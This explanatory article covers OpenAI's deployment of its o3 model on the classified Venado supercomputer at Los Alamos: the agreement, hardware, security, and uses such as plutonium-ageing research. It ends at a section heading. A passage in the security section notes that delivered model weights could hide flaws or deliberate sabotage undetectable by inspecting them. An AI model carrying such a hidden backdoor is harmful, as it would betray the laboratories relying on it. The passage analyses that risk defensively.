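# OpenAI's models at the US National Laboratories

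## What OpenAI and the laboratories agreed in January 2025

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its newest AI models to scientists at the US National Laboratories. Its only firm commitment was to put a copy of one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for researchers from the three laboratories that design American nuclear weapons to share. Los Alamos published its own announcement the same day. By the end of August the model was running on a classified network, which carries secret data and has no connection to the internet.

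### The laboratories and the models

The National Laboratories are the 17 research laboratories of the US Department of Energy. *Our Labs*, an undated National Labs directory, lists 450 employees at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which works on nuclear fusion, and 10,000 or more each at Los Alamos and Sandia. Contractors run most of the laboratories for the department, according to *DOE National Laboratories*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics. Much of the laboratories' work is unrelated to weapons, including research on particle physics, batteries, the power grid, new materials and the climate.

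Three of the 17 are weapons laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024), Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear part of every American warhead, while Sandia designed the non-nuclear parts that arm, fuze and fire it, and fitted the finished weapon to the missile or aircraft that carries it. All three answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress set up inside the Department of Energy in 2000. NNSA looks after the warhead stockpile, works to prevent nuclear proliferation and nuclear terrorism, and supplies reactors to the Navy. The United States has observed a moratorium on explosive nuclear tests since 1992, so the laboratories have to judge the condition of ageing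 warheads by other means, including experiments and computer simulation. This programme, called stockpile stewardship, makes the weapons laboratories heavy users of supercomputers.

OpenAI offered the laboratories a reasoning model. An ordinary language model learns from a very large body of text to produce a reply to whatever a user types. A reasoning model has had further training to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which helps most with mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI's first was o1, and it gave later ones similar names, such as o3, so the group is called the "o-series".

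A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. OpenAI normally keeps the weights of its leading models to itself, and customers send their questions over the internet to computers that run the model for them. Secret work cannot be done this way because the questions themselves may be secret, so OpenAI had to supply the model to the laboratory to run on Venado.

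### What the two announcements promised

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it had signed an agreement with "the U.S. National Laboratories". It is unclear who that is, because the laboratories have no common operator, and even the three weapons laboratories have three different contractors. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), speaking only for itself, wrote that it had entered a partnership with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* described a deal "with the government". All three descriptions may be loosely right, but none identifies the party that signed.

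OpenAI promised to deploy "o1 or another o-series model", while Los Alamos wrote of the "latest o-series models". This loose wording let OpenAI supply a newer model by the time the machine was ready, and in August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model on Venado as o3. Neither party gave a delivery date in January or said whether OpenAI would keep replacing the model as better ones appeared. Replacement is a practical question because the installation is cut off from the internet and nobody can update it remotely.

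The two descriptions of the machine differ more. Los Alamos had installed Venado in 2024 with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each of which joins a conventional processor to the kind of accelerator that AI models run on. OpenAI described it as a computer built for breakthroughs in materials science, renewable energy and astrophysics. Los Alamos said that it would move Venado to a secure, classified network and that the purpose of the installation was "to conduct national security research". OpenAI did not mention the classified network, so someone who read only its announcement would have pictured a machine for open science. That was accurate for Venado's first year, but according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), "the plan was always to move the machine to a secure network".

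Both announcements agree on who would share Venado: researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Scientists at the other 14 laboratories were not included.

In its text, OpenAI said it would "work with Microsoft" on the deployment, called Microsoft its preferred partner for AI computing infrastructure, and thanked it for a lasting partnership. Los Alamos did not mention Microsoft, and neither did NNSA when it reported in August that the model was running. OpenAI also did not mention Microsoft when it described the Venado work again in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). In other government uses of OpenAI's models, Microsoft's role is clear because the models run in Azure, its cloud computing service. Venado is at Los Alamos, so Microsoft presumably did not host the model there. It may have helped with the engineering, or its role may have been mainly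 commercial. Neither company appears to have explained what Microsoft contributed.

Then come the intended uses. OpenAI listed six:

- speeding up basic science
- finding new ways to treat and prevent disease
- protecting computer systems and the power grid
- developing the country's energy resources and infrastructure
- detecting natural and man-made threats, such as biological and cyber threats, before they emerge
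- deepening the understanding of mathematics and high-energy physics

Los Alamos printed the same six items in the same words but a different order, so the two sides evidently worked from a shared text. OpenAI presented the items as ways the laboratories would use its models, while Los Alamos presented them as examples of what collaboration between laboratories and industry could accomplish. The Los Alamos wording doesn't commit anyone to running any of them on Venado. Neither list includes nuclear weapons, which OpenAI covered in a separate paragraph.

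### The figure of 15,000 scientists

OpenAI wrote that the laboratories "host approximately 15,000 scientists" across a wide range of disciplines. This was the only number of people it gave, and it described the laboratory system rather than the agreement. Some reporters treated it as part of the agreement. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI would give about 15,000 scientists access to its latest models. The Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI's models for national security research* reported that up to 15,000 scientists would have access to Venado itself, and attributed this to OpenAI's news release, which did not say it. The Decoder placed all 15,000 at the three weapons laboratories and reported that they planned to use the models.

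The figure cannot be a count of Venado's users, because OpenAI applied it to the National Laboratories as a whole and opened Venado to only three of them. *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*, which OpenAI published later, describes the deal as enabling access for Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and gives no number.

It is also unclear whom the 15,000 figure counts. In November 2025 the Department of Energy put its scientists, engineers and technical staff at roughly 40,000, in a statement reproduced in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The staff numbers in the National Labs directory add up to about 60,000. A narrow definition of "scientist" might bring either total down to 15,000, but OpenAI gave neither a definition nor a source. For The Decoder's version to be right, nearly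 half of the staff at the three weapons laboratories would have to be scientists with plans to use the model, since the Congressional Research Service's staffing figures for those laboratories come to about 33,000 for 2022.

Users would also need a security clearance once Venado had moved to the classified network. The number of people who have used the model there is not public. NNSA did not give a figure in August 2025, and neither did OpenAI in December.

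### Venado and the everyday use of ChatGPT

Part of the confusion arises because laboratory staff were using OpenAI's models well before the agreement. Los Alamos said in its announcement that people across the National Laboratories regularly used them for "hundreds of applications", including energy work, designing new materials and developing quantum algorithms. They can't have been using the copy on Venado for this work, because it did not yet exist.

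Los Alamos and Sandia had access to ChatGPT through other channels. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) records that Los Alamos had subscriptions to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations and runs for them. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, Sandia set up a separate instance of ChatGPT in its own part of Microsoft's cloud so that employees could ask questions that were sensitive but not classified. Two days before the Los Alamos deal, OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT Gov, which government agencies could install in their own Microsoft cloud accounts.

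| Channel | Where the model runs | Who it is for | Material it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI's managed online service | Subscribing organisations, Los Alamos among them | Unclassified |
| SandiaAI Chat | Sandia's own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud | Sandia employees | Sensitive but unclassified |
| ChatGPT Gov | An agency's own Azure cloud | Government agencies | Sensitive and non-public; in January 2025 OpenAI was still considering classified versions |
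| The Venado copy | The supercomputer at Los Alamos | Researchers at the three weapons laboratories | Classified, once the machine had moved |

The laboratories had already used OpenAI's models before the agreement, which gave the weapons laboratories a place to use one on secret material. Los Alamos similarly wrote that using the models on a classified system "will allow even deeper contributions". Claims about how widely laboratory scientists use OpenAI's models are therefore little evidence of use on Venado unless they name it.

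### How each side described the nuclear work

OpenAI said that the laboratories lead a nuclear security programme aimed at "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide". It called the use of its models in this work "highly consequential" and said that supporting it is part of the company's commitment to national security. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances.

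Taken by itself, the first sentence describes only part of what the three laboratories do. By NNSA's own account, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, their primary mission is research to support "nuclear weapons design, simulation, modeling, and experimental capabilities". Securing nuclear materials around the world belongs mostly to a separate NNSA mission, nonproliferation. For fiscal year 2025, in which the deal fell, the president asked for $19.9 billion for NNSA's weapons activities and $2.5 billion for nonproliferation. Those sums also pay for factories and other sites, so they are only a rough guide to the laboratories' own work. A general reader would hardly have taken OpenAI's phrase to include work on the warheads themselves. Many people in the weapons programme would say in its defence that a reliable deterrent itself reduces the risk of nuclear war, which would put maintaining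 warheads under the first half of the phrase.

Los Alamos's announcement used the broader phrase "national security research" and did not include the word "nuclear". The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said threats to the nation were becoming "more complex and more pressing". This language could cover weapons design, nonproliferation, and much else.

News outlets described the nuclear work in different terms. Engadget's headline used the phrase "nuclear weapon safety", with "Wait, what?" underneath. Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership* kept OpenAI's own term, nuclear security, and quoted the paragraph in full. Gizmodo's headline was *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game*. Engadget's wording was the most misleading, because safety has a narrow technical meaning in nuclear weapons work, roughly that a warhead must not go off by accident. OpenAI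 had not offered to work on that, and the only safety it mentioned in the paragraph was AI safety. Gizmodo's headline was the crudest, but it was closer than OpenAI's description to the main business of the laboratories that would share the machine.

NNSA partly answered the question in August, when it named the study of how plutonium ages as one of the first uses for the model. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) lists plutonium ageing research under weapons activities, in the programme that also funds weapons design and certification. The work on Venado was therefore broader than a plain reading of OpenAI's January paragraph would suggest, though the paragraph did not rule it out.

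### The week of the announcement

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure. On 28 January OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which Semafor's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for US government agencies* (2025) interpreted as deepening the company's ties with the new administration. On 30 January OpenAI announced the laboratory agreement at a meeting in Washington. Axios reported that Altman, members of Congress and administration representatives attended, and that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's head of product, was due to give them an off-the-record demonstration of unreleased technology. OpenAI had not previewed products for government officials in this way before.

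Axios and Engadget both treated the deal as part of an effort to please the new president, and Engadget pointed out that Altman had personally given $1 million to the inauguration. The time and place of the announcement support that reading, but the technical contacts behind the deal had been going on for half a year. OpenAI's own chronology begins in July 2024, under President Biden, with a joint project on the safe use of AI in biology laboratories. Los Alamos published a report on an early version of o1 that October. Researchers from Los Alamos and Livermore visited OpenAI later the same month, and OpenAI staff went to Livermore in December.

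### What remains unpublished

The contract does not appear to be public. In January, neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos stated a price or said whether any money changed hands. They also did not say how long the arrangement would last or whether it was a purchased licence, a loan of the model, a research agreement under which both contribute, or something else. Judging the deal requires knowing these terms, as well as whether OpenAI can withdraw the model, what happens to the weights when the arrangement ends, and whether the company learns anything from how the weapons laboratories use the model.

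OpenAI disclosed more about the terms of related agreements than about those for Venado. It said that use of ChatGPT Gov was subject to its usage policies, which also apply to its other services. It made no such statement about Venado, but promised to review use cases. When it signed a further agreement with the Department of Energy in December 2025, it said the agreement was a memorandum of understanding and that specific projects would need separate agreements. It mentioned the Venado installation as existing work but did not describe its terms.

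OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives some idea of what such documents can contain. The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records of that work. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) used those records to report that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a request. The Pentagon contract is separate from the laboratories' agreement and doesn't show what that agreement contains. But OpenAI trains its public models to decline many questions about nuclear weapons, and weapons scientists ask such questions as part of their work. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratories said in January whether the copy for Venado would behave differently from the public models.

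## How the model was installed and runs on the Venado supercomputer

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Joshua Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026 and published the article that April. OpenAI and Los Alamos did not mention the delivery in their own announcements, so these details come from his reporting.

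The guards and locks make sense, since a thief with the weights could run o3 without OpenAI's knowledge and retrain it to answer questions OpenAI had trained it to refuse. The article's title is slightly imprecise, since ChatGPT is OpenAI's online product and Los Alamos received o3, one of the models behind it at the time.

### From delivery to launch

Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has described how the model was installed. Besides the weights, the laboratory needed software to spread them over many chips and send questions to the model. Most AI servers pair Nvidia's accelerators with Intel or AMD processors, but Venado uses Nvidia's own processors, which follow a different design called Arm, so some of OpenAI's software may have needed adapting. Security staff would also have had to approve anything from outside before it went onto a classified machine. This work could account for much of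 the time between the delivery in May and the official launch on 28 August.

In the same months, the laboratory moved Venado from an open network to a classified one, presumably by changing connections and access rights rather than physically moving the machine. Accounts differ on when this happened. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), published in mid-May, describes the move as under way, but in it Mark Chadwick, the laboratory's associate director for simulation and computation, speaks of the move in the past tense. A community newsletter in June still described it as upcoming.

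| Published | Source | When Venado moved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Los Alamos National Laboratory | It "will be moved" |
| 15 May 2025 | Los Alamos National Laboratory | "as it moves"; Chadwick said the move "happened quickly" |
| 11 June 2025 | Los Alamos National Laboratory newsletter | It "will be moved" |
| 28 August 2025 | Los Alamos National Laboratory and National Nuclear Security Administration | "earlier this year" |
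| April 2026 | Vox | "in August" |

The newsletter is weak evidence because it reprinted the January text word for word. Chadwick's remark is stronger evidence because he was a senior official responsible for this kind of computing and was speaking at the time. "Earlier this year" would also be an odd way to describe, on 28 August, something that had happened that same month. Most likely, the move began by mid-May, the laboratory announced in August that the model was in service, and Vox then gave August as the date of the move itself. Alternatively, the laboratory may have begun disconnecting the machine in May and received final approval for classified work only in August, in which case all the accounts are roughly right.

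The date of the move affects how long anybody could have used o3 on Venado for unclassified science. There was almost no time if the move was complete in May, but there may have been up to three months if it came in August. Vox wrote that "the system" at first served a wide range of scientific research, but this could refer to Venado's first year, before o3 arrived.

At the launch, Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computer of this kind. Los Alamos described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model, which was true when the briefcases arrived, but OpenAI released o3's successor, GPT-5, on 7 August, three weeks before the launch.

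### The machine

Venado consists of dozens of cabinets, each about eight feet tall, in a 44,000-square-foot hall that houses six supercomputers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Venado with Nvidia's chips, and Los Alamos inaugurated it in April 2024 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos*, 2024).

The machine contains two kinds of superchip, Nvidia's term for two processors joined in one module. Each of the 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips combines a Grace central processing unit (CPU) with a Hopper graphics processing unit (GPU). A CPU is good at long sequences of varied instructions, such as running an operating system or deciding which data to fetch next. A GPU performs the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, and a language model consists almost entirely of such arithmetic. The two processors exchange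 data over a very fast link called NVLink-C2C, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2022) singled out when it announced the machine.

The other 920 modules are Grace CPU superchips. Each has 144 processor cores and no GPU, which suits older simulation programs that nobody has rewritten for GPUs. OpenAI's model runs on the Grace Hopper GPUs, so the CPU modules have little effect on how it runs.

TOP500 (2026), a ranking of supercomputers by their speed at solving a very large set of equations, put Venado 26th in the world in June 2026. It scored 98.5 petaflops, or 98.5 million billion calculations a second, and drew about 1.7 megawatts of power. Los Alamos had reported it as 19th in August 2025, and Vox as 22nd the following April. Its rank has fallen because newer and larger machines have entered the list, not because it has slowed down. Some of them use the same Grace Hopper chips, including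 the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI, which scored more than twice as much as Venado in June 2026, and a machine owned by the oil company ExxonMobil, which scored about 1.7 times as much.

Vox also credited Venado with about 10 exaflops, or 10 billion billion calculations a second, which is roughly a hundred times its TOP500 score. The two figures differ because they are based on numbers of different precision. Los Alamos, HPE and Nvidia promised 10 exaflops of "peak AI performance" in 2022 without giving the precision, and Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer* later noted reports that the rating assumed 8-bit numbers. A TOP500 score of 10 exaflops would make Venado the fastest computer in the world by a wide margin, since only five machines exceeded one exaflop in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

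The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, but a chip can process far more of them in the same time. Physical simulations usually need the higher precision because they repeat a calculation many times, and small rounding errors can build up. Language models tolerate coarse rounding well because each result depends on the combined effect of many weights.

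The 10-exaflop figure is generous even for 8-bit work. Divided among 2,560 GPUs, it comes to 3.9 petaflops each, which matches the maximum Nvidia advertises for a Hopper chip when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. Without that shortcut, the total is about 5 exaflops. Both totals are theoretical maximums, while the TOP500 figure of 98.5 petaflops was measured. The TOP500 figure is therefore the better guide to Venado's speed at conventional simulation, and the 8-bit figure is a loose upper limit on its speed at running a model like o3.

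### How an isolated computer answers a question

Everything needed to run o3 is at Los Alamos. Language models of this kind work in broadly the same way wherever they run, so the steps on Venado should be close to these:

1. The software copies the weights from Venado's storage into the fast memory attached to the GPUs, dividing them among several chips because they are too large for one. They stay there while the model is in service.
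2. A scientist types a question at a desktop computer on the classified network. Users told Vox that this feels much like using ChatGPT. Those at Livermore and Sandia need a secure line to Los Alamos.
3. The software cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number.
4. The GPUs put those numbers through a long series of multiplications with the weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the whole step.
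5. A reasoning model such as o3 first produces a long stretch of working in this way, and then the answer, which the software sends back to the scientist's screen.

No step involves OpenAI's computers. The model's weights do not change when it answers a question, so it does not learn the secrets that people type into it. The laboratory may keep records of the conversations in separate files.

A model on the same network as a set of files does not have their contents until somebody pastes the material into a question, connects software that looks up documents and adds them to the question, or trains the model further on the data. Vox wrote that the chatbot "now has access to" some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data, but Los Alamos has not said which of these methods it has used with o3. Some of the data may be out of the model's reach altogether. Gary Grider, who directs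 high-performance computing at the laboratory, showed Keating an archive of magnetic tapes so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network.

Los Alamos has developed URSA, a set of AI agents that propose hypotheses, start simulations and analyse the output, and Nvidia reports that it runs on Venado. Such agents send a language model one request after another and act on the replies, so people need not type every question themselves. Nvidia did not say whether URSA uses o3 or another model there.

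### How much of Venado a model needs

OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. That fits on a single ordinary storage drive, which can easily be carried in a briefcase.

Running the model is harder, because the weights must sit in the GPUs' fast memory. Nvidia has sold the Grace Hopper superchip with either 96 GB or 144 GB of it, and Los Alamos did not specify the version when it launched the model. With 96 GB each, 1,000 ÷ 96 is 10.4, so the weights need at least 11 chips. The number changes with the size of the model and with how many bytes each weight takes:

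| Hypothetical model | Memory for the weights | Chips with 96 GB | Chips with 144 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 11 | 7 |
| 1 trillion weights, 2 bytes each | 2,000 GB | 21 | 14 |
| 10 trillion weights, 1 byte each | 10,000 GB | 105 | 70 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need working memory for every conversation in progress. A reasoning model uses a lot of it because its reasoning can run to many pages. If engineers gave each copy of the one-trillion-weight model 16 of the smaller chips, the whole machine could hold 160 copies. Even the largest model in the table would take up only about 4 per cent of Venado's GPUs, so fitting o3 onto the machine was probably never the difficulty.

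Serving many people quickly is more demanding. In the simplest design, the chips read all the weights to produce each token. A 96 GB Grace Hopper chip can read its fast memory at about 4,000 GB a second, so 11 of them together could read 1,000 GB of weights about 44 times a second. One user would then see at most 44 tokens a second, and 5,000 tokens of working would take nearly two minutes. Engineers do better in practice because many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the chips can advance many conversations during one reading of the weights. But the example shows why memory speed often limits a chatbot more than arithmetic speed, which is measured in exaflops.

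Grider told Vox that demand for the model was immediately overwhelming. Los Alamos hasn't said how many chips it devotes to o3. A GPU running o3 can't run a simulation at the same time, so users could have to wait even on a large computer if most of it is busy with other work.

### What the isolated copy lacks

The copy of o3 on Venado cannot search the web, as o3 in ChatGPT could, so it can draw only on its training and on documents the laboratory supplies. This matters less for weapons work, since much of the relevant literature is classified and was never on the web. It matters more when a question depends on recent open research, or when the model's recall of a paper is incomplete.

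The copy also stays as it was on the day it arrived. OpenAI replaces and adjusts the models in its online services without customers having to do anything, but putting a new model on Venado would mean delivering it, loading it and getting new approval from security staff. This helps scientists, who can repeat last year's test on exactly the same model, which is often impossible with an online service.

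Nobody has announced a replacement for o3. In December 2025, OpenAI referred only to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, and OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) used the same phrase seven months later. Keating was still describing o3 after his visit in January 2026. OpenAI's new commitments to the laboratories in July 2026 contain nothing about a newer model for Venado. OpenAI and Los Alamos may have replaced o3 without saying so, since they would not have to publicise a change on a classified machine. If they have not, the weapons laboratories still share the model that arrived in May 2025, while scientists doing unclassified work can use much newer ones online.

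### The cost of the move, and the successor machines

Venado spent its first year on open science. According to Vox, the move to the classified network cut off some projects that were still running. Los Alamos has not published a list of them, but its accounts of that first year show the kind of work the machine made possible.

One group used Venado to build fast approximate formulas for the forces between atoms, which let researchers simulate new materials with less computation. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote that the group ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day and could produce a new model of these forces within 24 hours, a task that had previously taken weeks. Another group trained an AI model with 3 billion parameters (weights) to predict how materials crack. Earlier scientific models of this type mostly had fewer than a million parameters and needed retraining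 for every new material. The new model covered five materials: steel, tungsten, aluminium, shale and an explosive.

Some open research continued. The group that studied cracking had run most of its physics simulations on Chicoma, another Los Alamos supercomputer, and used Venado mainly to generate training data and train the model. The research also included an explosive, which suggests that Venado's "open" year was not wholly separate from weapons science, and the laboratory pointed out the uses of this research in weapons design. The projects that lost most were probably those that needed many modern GPUs and whose staff or data could not move to a classified network.

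Los Alamos planned to make up for the loss with new machines. In August 2025 it expected to install another AI supercomputer for basic science in 2026. That autumn it announced two systems, Mission and Vision, both from HPE and Nvidia. The lab said Mission would run "exclusively in the classified space", where it will replace an older supercomputer called Crossroads. Vision will serve unclassified research in fields such as materials, energy and medicine, so it will restore what open science lost when Venado moved.

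Neither Mission nor Vision is complete. Vox reported in April 2026 that the laboratory planned to have both running that summer, but by July it planned to have only a single server for testing that summer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers*, 2026). The first part of Mission, called Starlight, was due later in 2026. NNSA (2026) expects full deployment of the two systems in 2027 and 2028, while Nvidia expects both to be operational in 2027. Researchers doing unclassified work will therefore have gone without a direct successor to Venado for at least about two years. A smaller system, Veritas, will arrive alongside Mission and Vision and serve research that the laboratory funds from its discretionary budget.

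Los Alamos wrote that each of the new GPUs, which Nvidia calls Rubin, is designed for more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's. Starlight will have two racks, and Nvidia's standard rack of this type contains 72 GPUs. If the chips perform as designed, those 144 GPUs will match the AI performance of more than 1,700 of Venado's 2,560, giving Starlight about two-thirds of Venado's capacity for running a language model. The full Mission system would have far more.

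Los Alamos, NNSA and Nvidia did not mention OpenAI in their July descriptions of the new machines, so it is unclear whether Mission will run one of the company's models. They also gave no retirement date for Venado. Grider told Vox that a supercomputer at the laboratory now lasts three to five years, which would put Venado's replacement between 2027 and 2029.

### Security on and around Venado

The installation put OpenAI's most closely guarded files beside some of the government's. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Jacob Wentz noted that foreign governments already try to steal from American AI companies because unreleased weights and training data would speed up their own development. He argued that if those companies work closely with the nuclear laboratories, intruders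 have more systems to attack and more to find in each.

Wentz also worried that if a foreign intelligence service broke into a laboratory system to steal an AI company's trade secrets, American officials might mistake it for an attempt to learn about nuclear weapons and respond much more forcefully than they would to commercial theft. He recognised that the risk of a stronger response could deter some attackers, but an attack that did occur would be more likely to escalate.

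This argument is hard to apply to Venado itself. Wentz wrote that classified weapons systems sit on isolated networks and that most of the danger lay in the less restricted systems around them. An attacker on the internet should have no route to Venado and would need an insider, tampered equipment or an infected storage device. In one such attack, Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. But these attacks are slow and expensive, and somebody who only wanted o3's weights would have had easier targets, because OpenAI ran the same model on internet-connected servers for its paying customers.

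There is also less reason to fear that officials would misunderstand an intrusion on Venado. An intruder who reached its copy of o3 would have broken into a computer used for nuclear weapons research. Officials who treated this as an attack on a nuclear system would be right about the target, whatever the intruder wanted.

Installing the model created one risk that Wentz did not discuss. Each delivery from OpenAI brings outside files onto an isolated network, and those files could contain a hidden flaw or deliberate sabotage. Inspectors can check that the files match what OpenAI sent, but they cannot tell how the model will behave in every situation by reading through a trillion numbers. This gives the laboratory a reason to accept new models rarely, even though that means working with an old one.

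The risks are different on the connected systems. When laboratory staff use ChatGPT or OpenAI's other online services, the weights stay on the provider's servers. A thief who broke into the laboratory's unclassified network would not find the weights, but might find scientists' questions, unclassified documents and the digital keys to cloud accounts. Wentz's warning about weaker partners applies directly here. He cited Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data without attacking the best-defended networks.

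The theft that Wentz feared officials would misread could happen only on a system that holds both a company's weights and nuclear-related work and is open to outside attack. Venado holds both but is not open to outside attack. ChatGPT Enterprise is open to attack, but the weights and nuclear-related work are not together on it. Sandia's chatbot comes closer to meeting both conditions because the model and the laboratory's sensitive unclassified material share a commercial cloud, although Microsoft controls the part that holds the weights. Joint projects to train new models on laboratory data could meet both. Wentz was particularly concerned about the American Science Cloud, a proposed federal platform for sharing such data with universities and companies, whose design was not yet settled when he wrote. He recommended that the most sensitive data stay inside the laboratories.

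## What the nuclear weapons laboratories use the model for

Officials have said that AI helps or could help the three weapons laboratories with tasks such as studying old plutonium and finding safer explosives. In 2026 they also began to describe AI as a way to design new weapons faster. Many of these statements are about AI or Venado in general, so only some are evidence of what scientists do with o3.

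### How the laboratories judge weapons without exploding them

The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to Vox. During those years, a laboratory that had doubts about a weapon could test one by exploding it. Under stockpile stewardship, the laboratories instead rely on records of those tests, computer simulation, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

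A simulation divides a weapon into many small cells and calculates how the pressure, temperature and movement in each one change from instant to instant. Scientists first simulate a past test and compare the result with what the instruments recorded. If the two agree, they can change one thing, such as the condition of an old part, and run the simulation again. Gary Grider, the computing director at Los Alamos, told Vox that scientists can give the simulated weapon "the disease that we want" and then blow it up in a thousand different ways. Conventional physics programs, not the language model, perform these calculations.

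Experiments supply measurements that the old records lack. At one Los Alamos facility, giant X-ray machines make high-speed films of mock weapon materials as they implode, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026). Engineers also fly test vehicles full of instruments to learn how much heat and vibration a weapon must survive on its way to a target.

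These methods work best for weapons that closely resemble those the country has already tested. When a method's results match an old test, that match is weaker evidence about a part with a new shape or material, so a change that improves a weapon in one respect can leave scientists less sure that the weapon works.

### What happens to old plutonium

When NNSA announced the launch of o3 on Venado, the most specific weapons use it named was studying how plutonium ages. Most American pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, date from before 1989, when the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado stopped production. Los Alamos has only recently resumed it. How long the old pits last therefore affects how many new ones the country needs, and how soon.

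Plutonium ages because it is radioactive. Plutonium-239, the main type in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so the share of atoms that decay in *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/24,100). Over 50 years, that is 0.14 per cent, or about one atom in 700. Each decaying atom emits a helium nucleus and turns into uranium, which recoils, and together the two knock roughly 2,500 neighbouring atoms out of position. Multiplying 0.0014 by 2,500 gives 3.5, so a typical atom in the metal is knocked out of place three or four times in 50 years.

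Most displaced atoms return to an orderly arrangement almost at once, but some do not, and the defects accumulate. The helium collects in tiny bubbles inside the metal, while uranium and other decay products slowly change its composition. These changes could alter the metal's density, strength and response to shock. Plutonium is complicated even when new, because it has six solid forms at ordinary pressure and their densities differ considerably.

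The original calculations for each weapon assumed fresh plutonium. If the aged metal behaves differently enough, the weapon might explode with less force than intended or fail. But the known changes are slow. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, judged that most types of pit would last at least a century. In 2019 JASON called for more research on ageing and urged the government to resume making pits as soon as possible. Scientists can speed up ageing in a sample by mixing in plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast, but they have to show that quick ageing has the same effects as slow ageing.

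### Where a language model fits in

NNSA did not explain how o3 would contribute to this research. The most likely uses are those scientists in other fields already have for such models: finding and comparing earlier reports, writing and repairing programs, analysing measurements and planning experiments. Models can also prepare simulations. In MADA, a system developed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, language models turn a plain-English request into the full set of input files that a physics program needs. In the podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Vox's Keating described a similar arrangement at Los Alamos, where he said scientists were "basically using ChatGPT to interface with these systems".

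A language model cannot measure how a 60-year-old piece of plutonium responds to a shock. It can give a published value or an estimate, but if nobody has done the experiment, the estimate needs to be checked. It also does not replace the simulation, which calculates the response from physical equations and laboratory data.

Some of o3's mistakes would also be easier to catch than others. If it writes a faulty program, scientists can run the program on an old test and see that the answer is wrong. It would be harder to notice that o3 had overlooked an important report in a literature search, because its reply might show no sign of the omission.

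It is unclear from NNSA's announcement how much of the plutonium work involves o3. NNSA wrote that "Venado will be used" for studying plutonium ageing, but Venado also runs simulations and other kinds of AI model. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reported the plutonium work as already under way, though NNSA had described it as a future use. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting head, said AI was already helping to analyse diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run facilities better, but she was talking about AI across the agency. NNSA also listed one use outside nuclear weapons, developing safeguards against biological threats. Neither NNSA in August 2025 nor Vox the following April reported a finding about plutonium from work with the model.

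### Aires Tide, a test vehicle that AI helped to design

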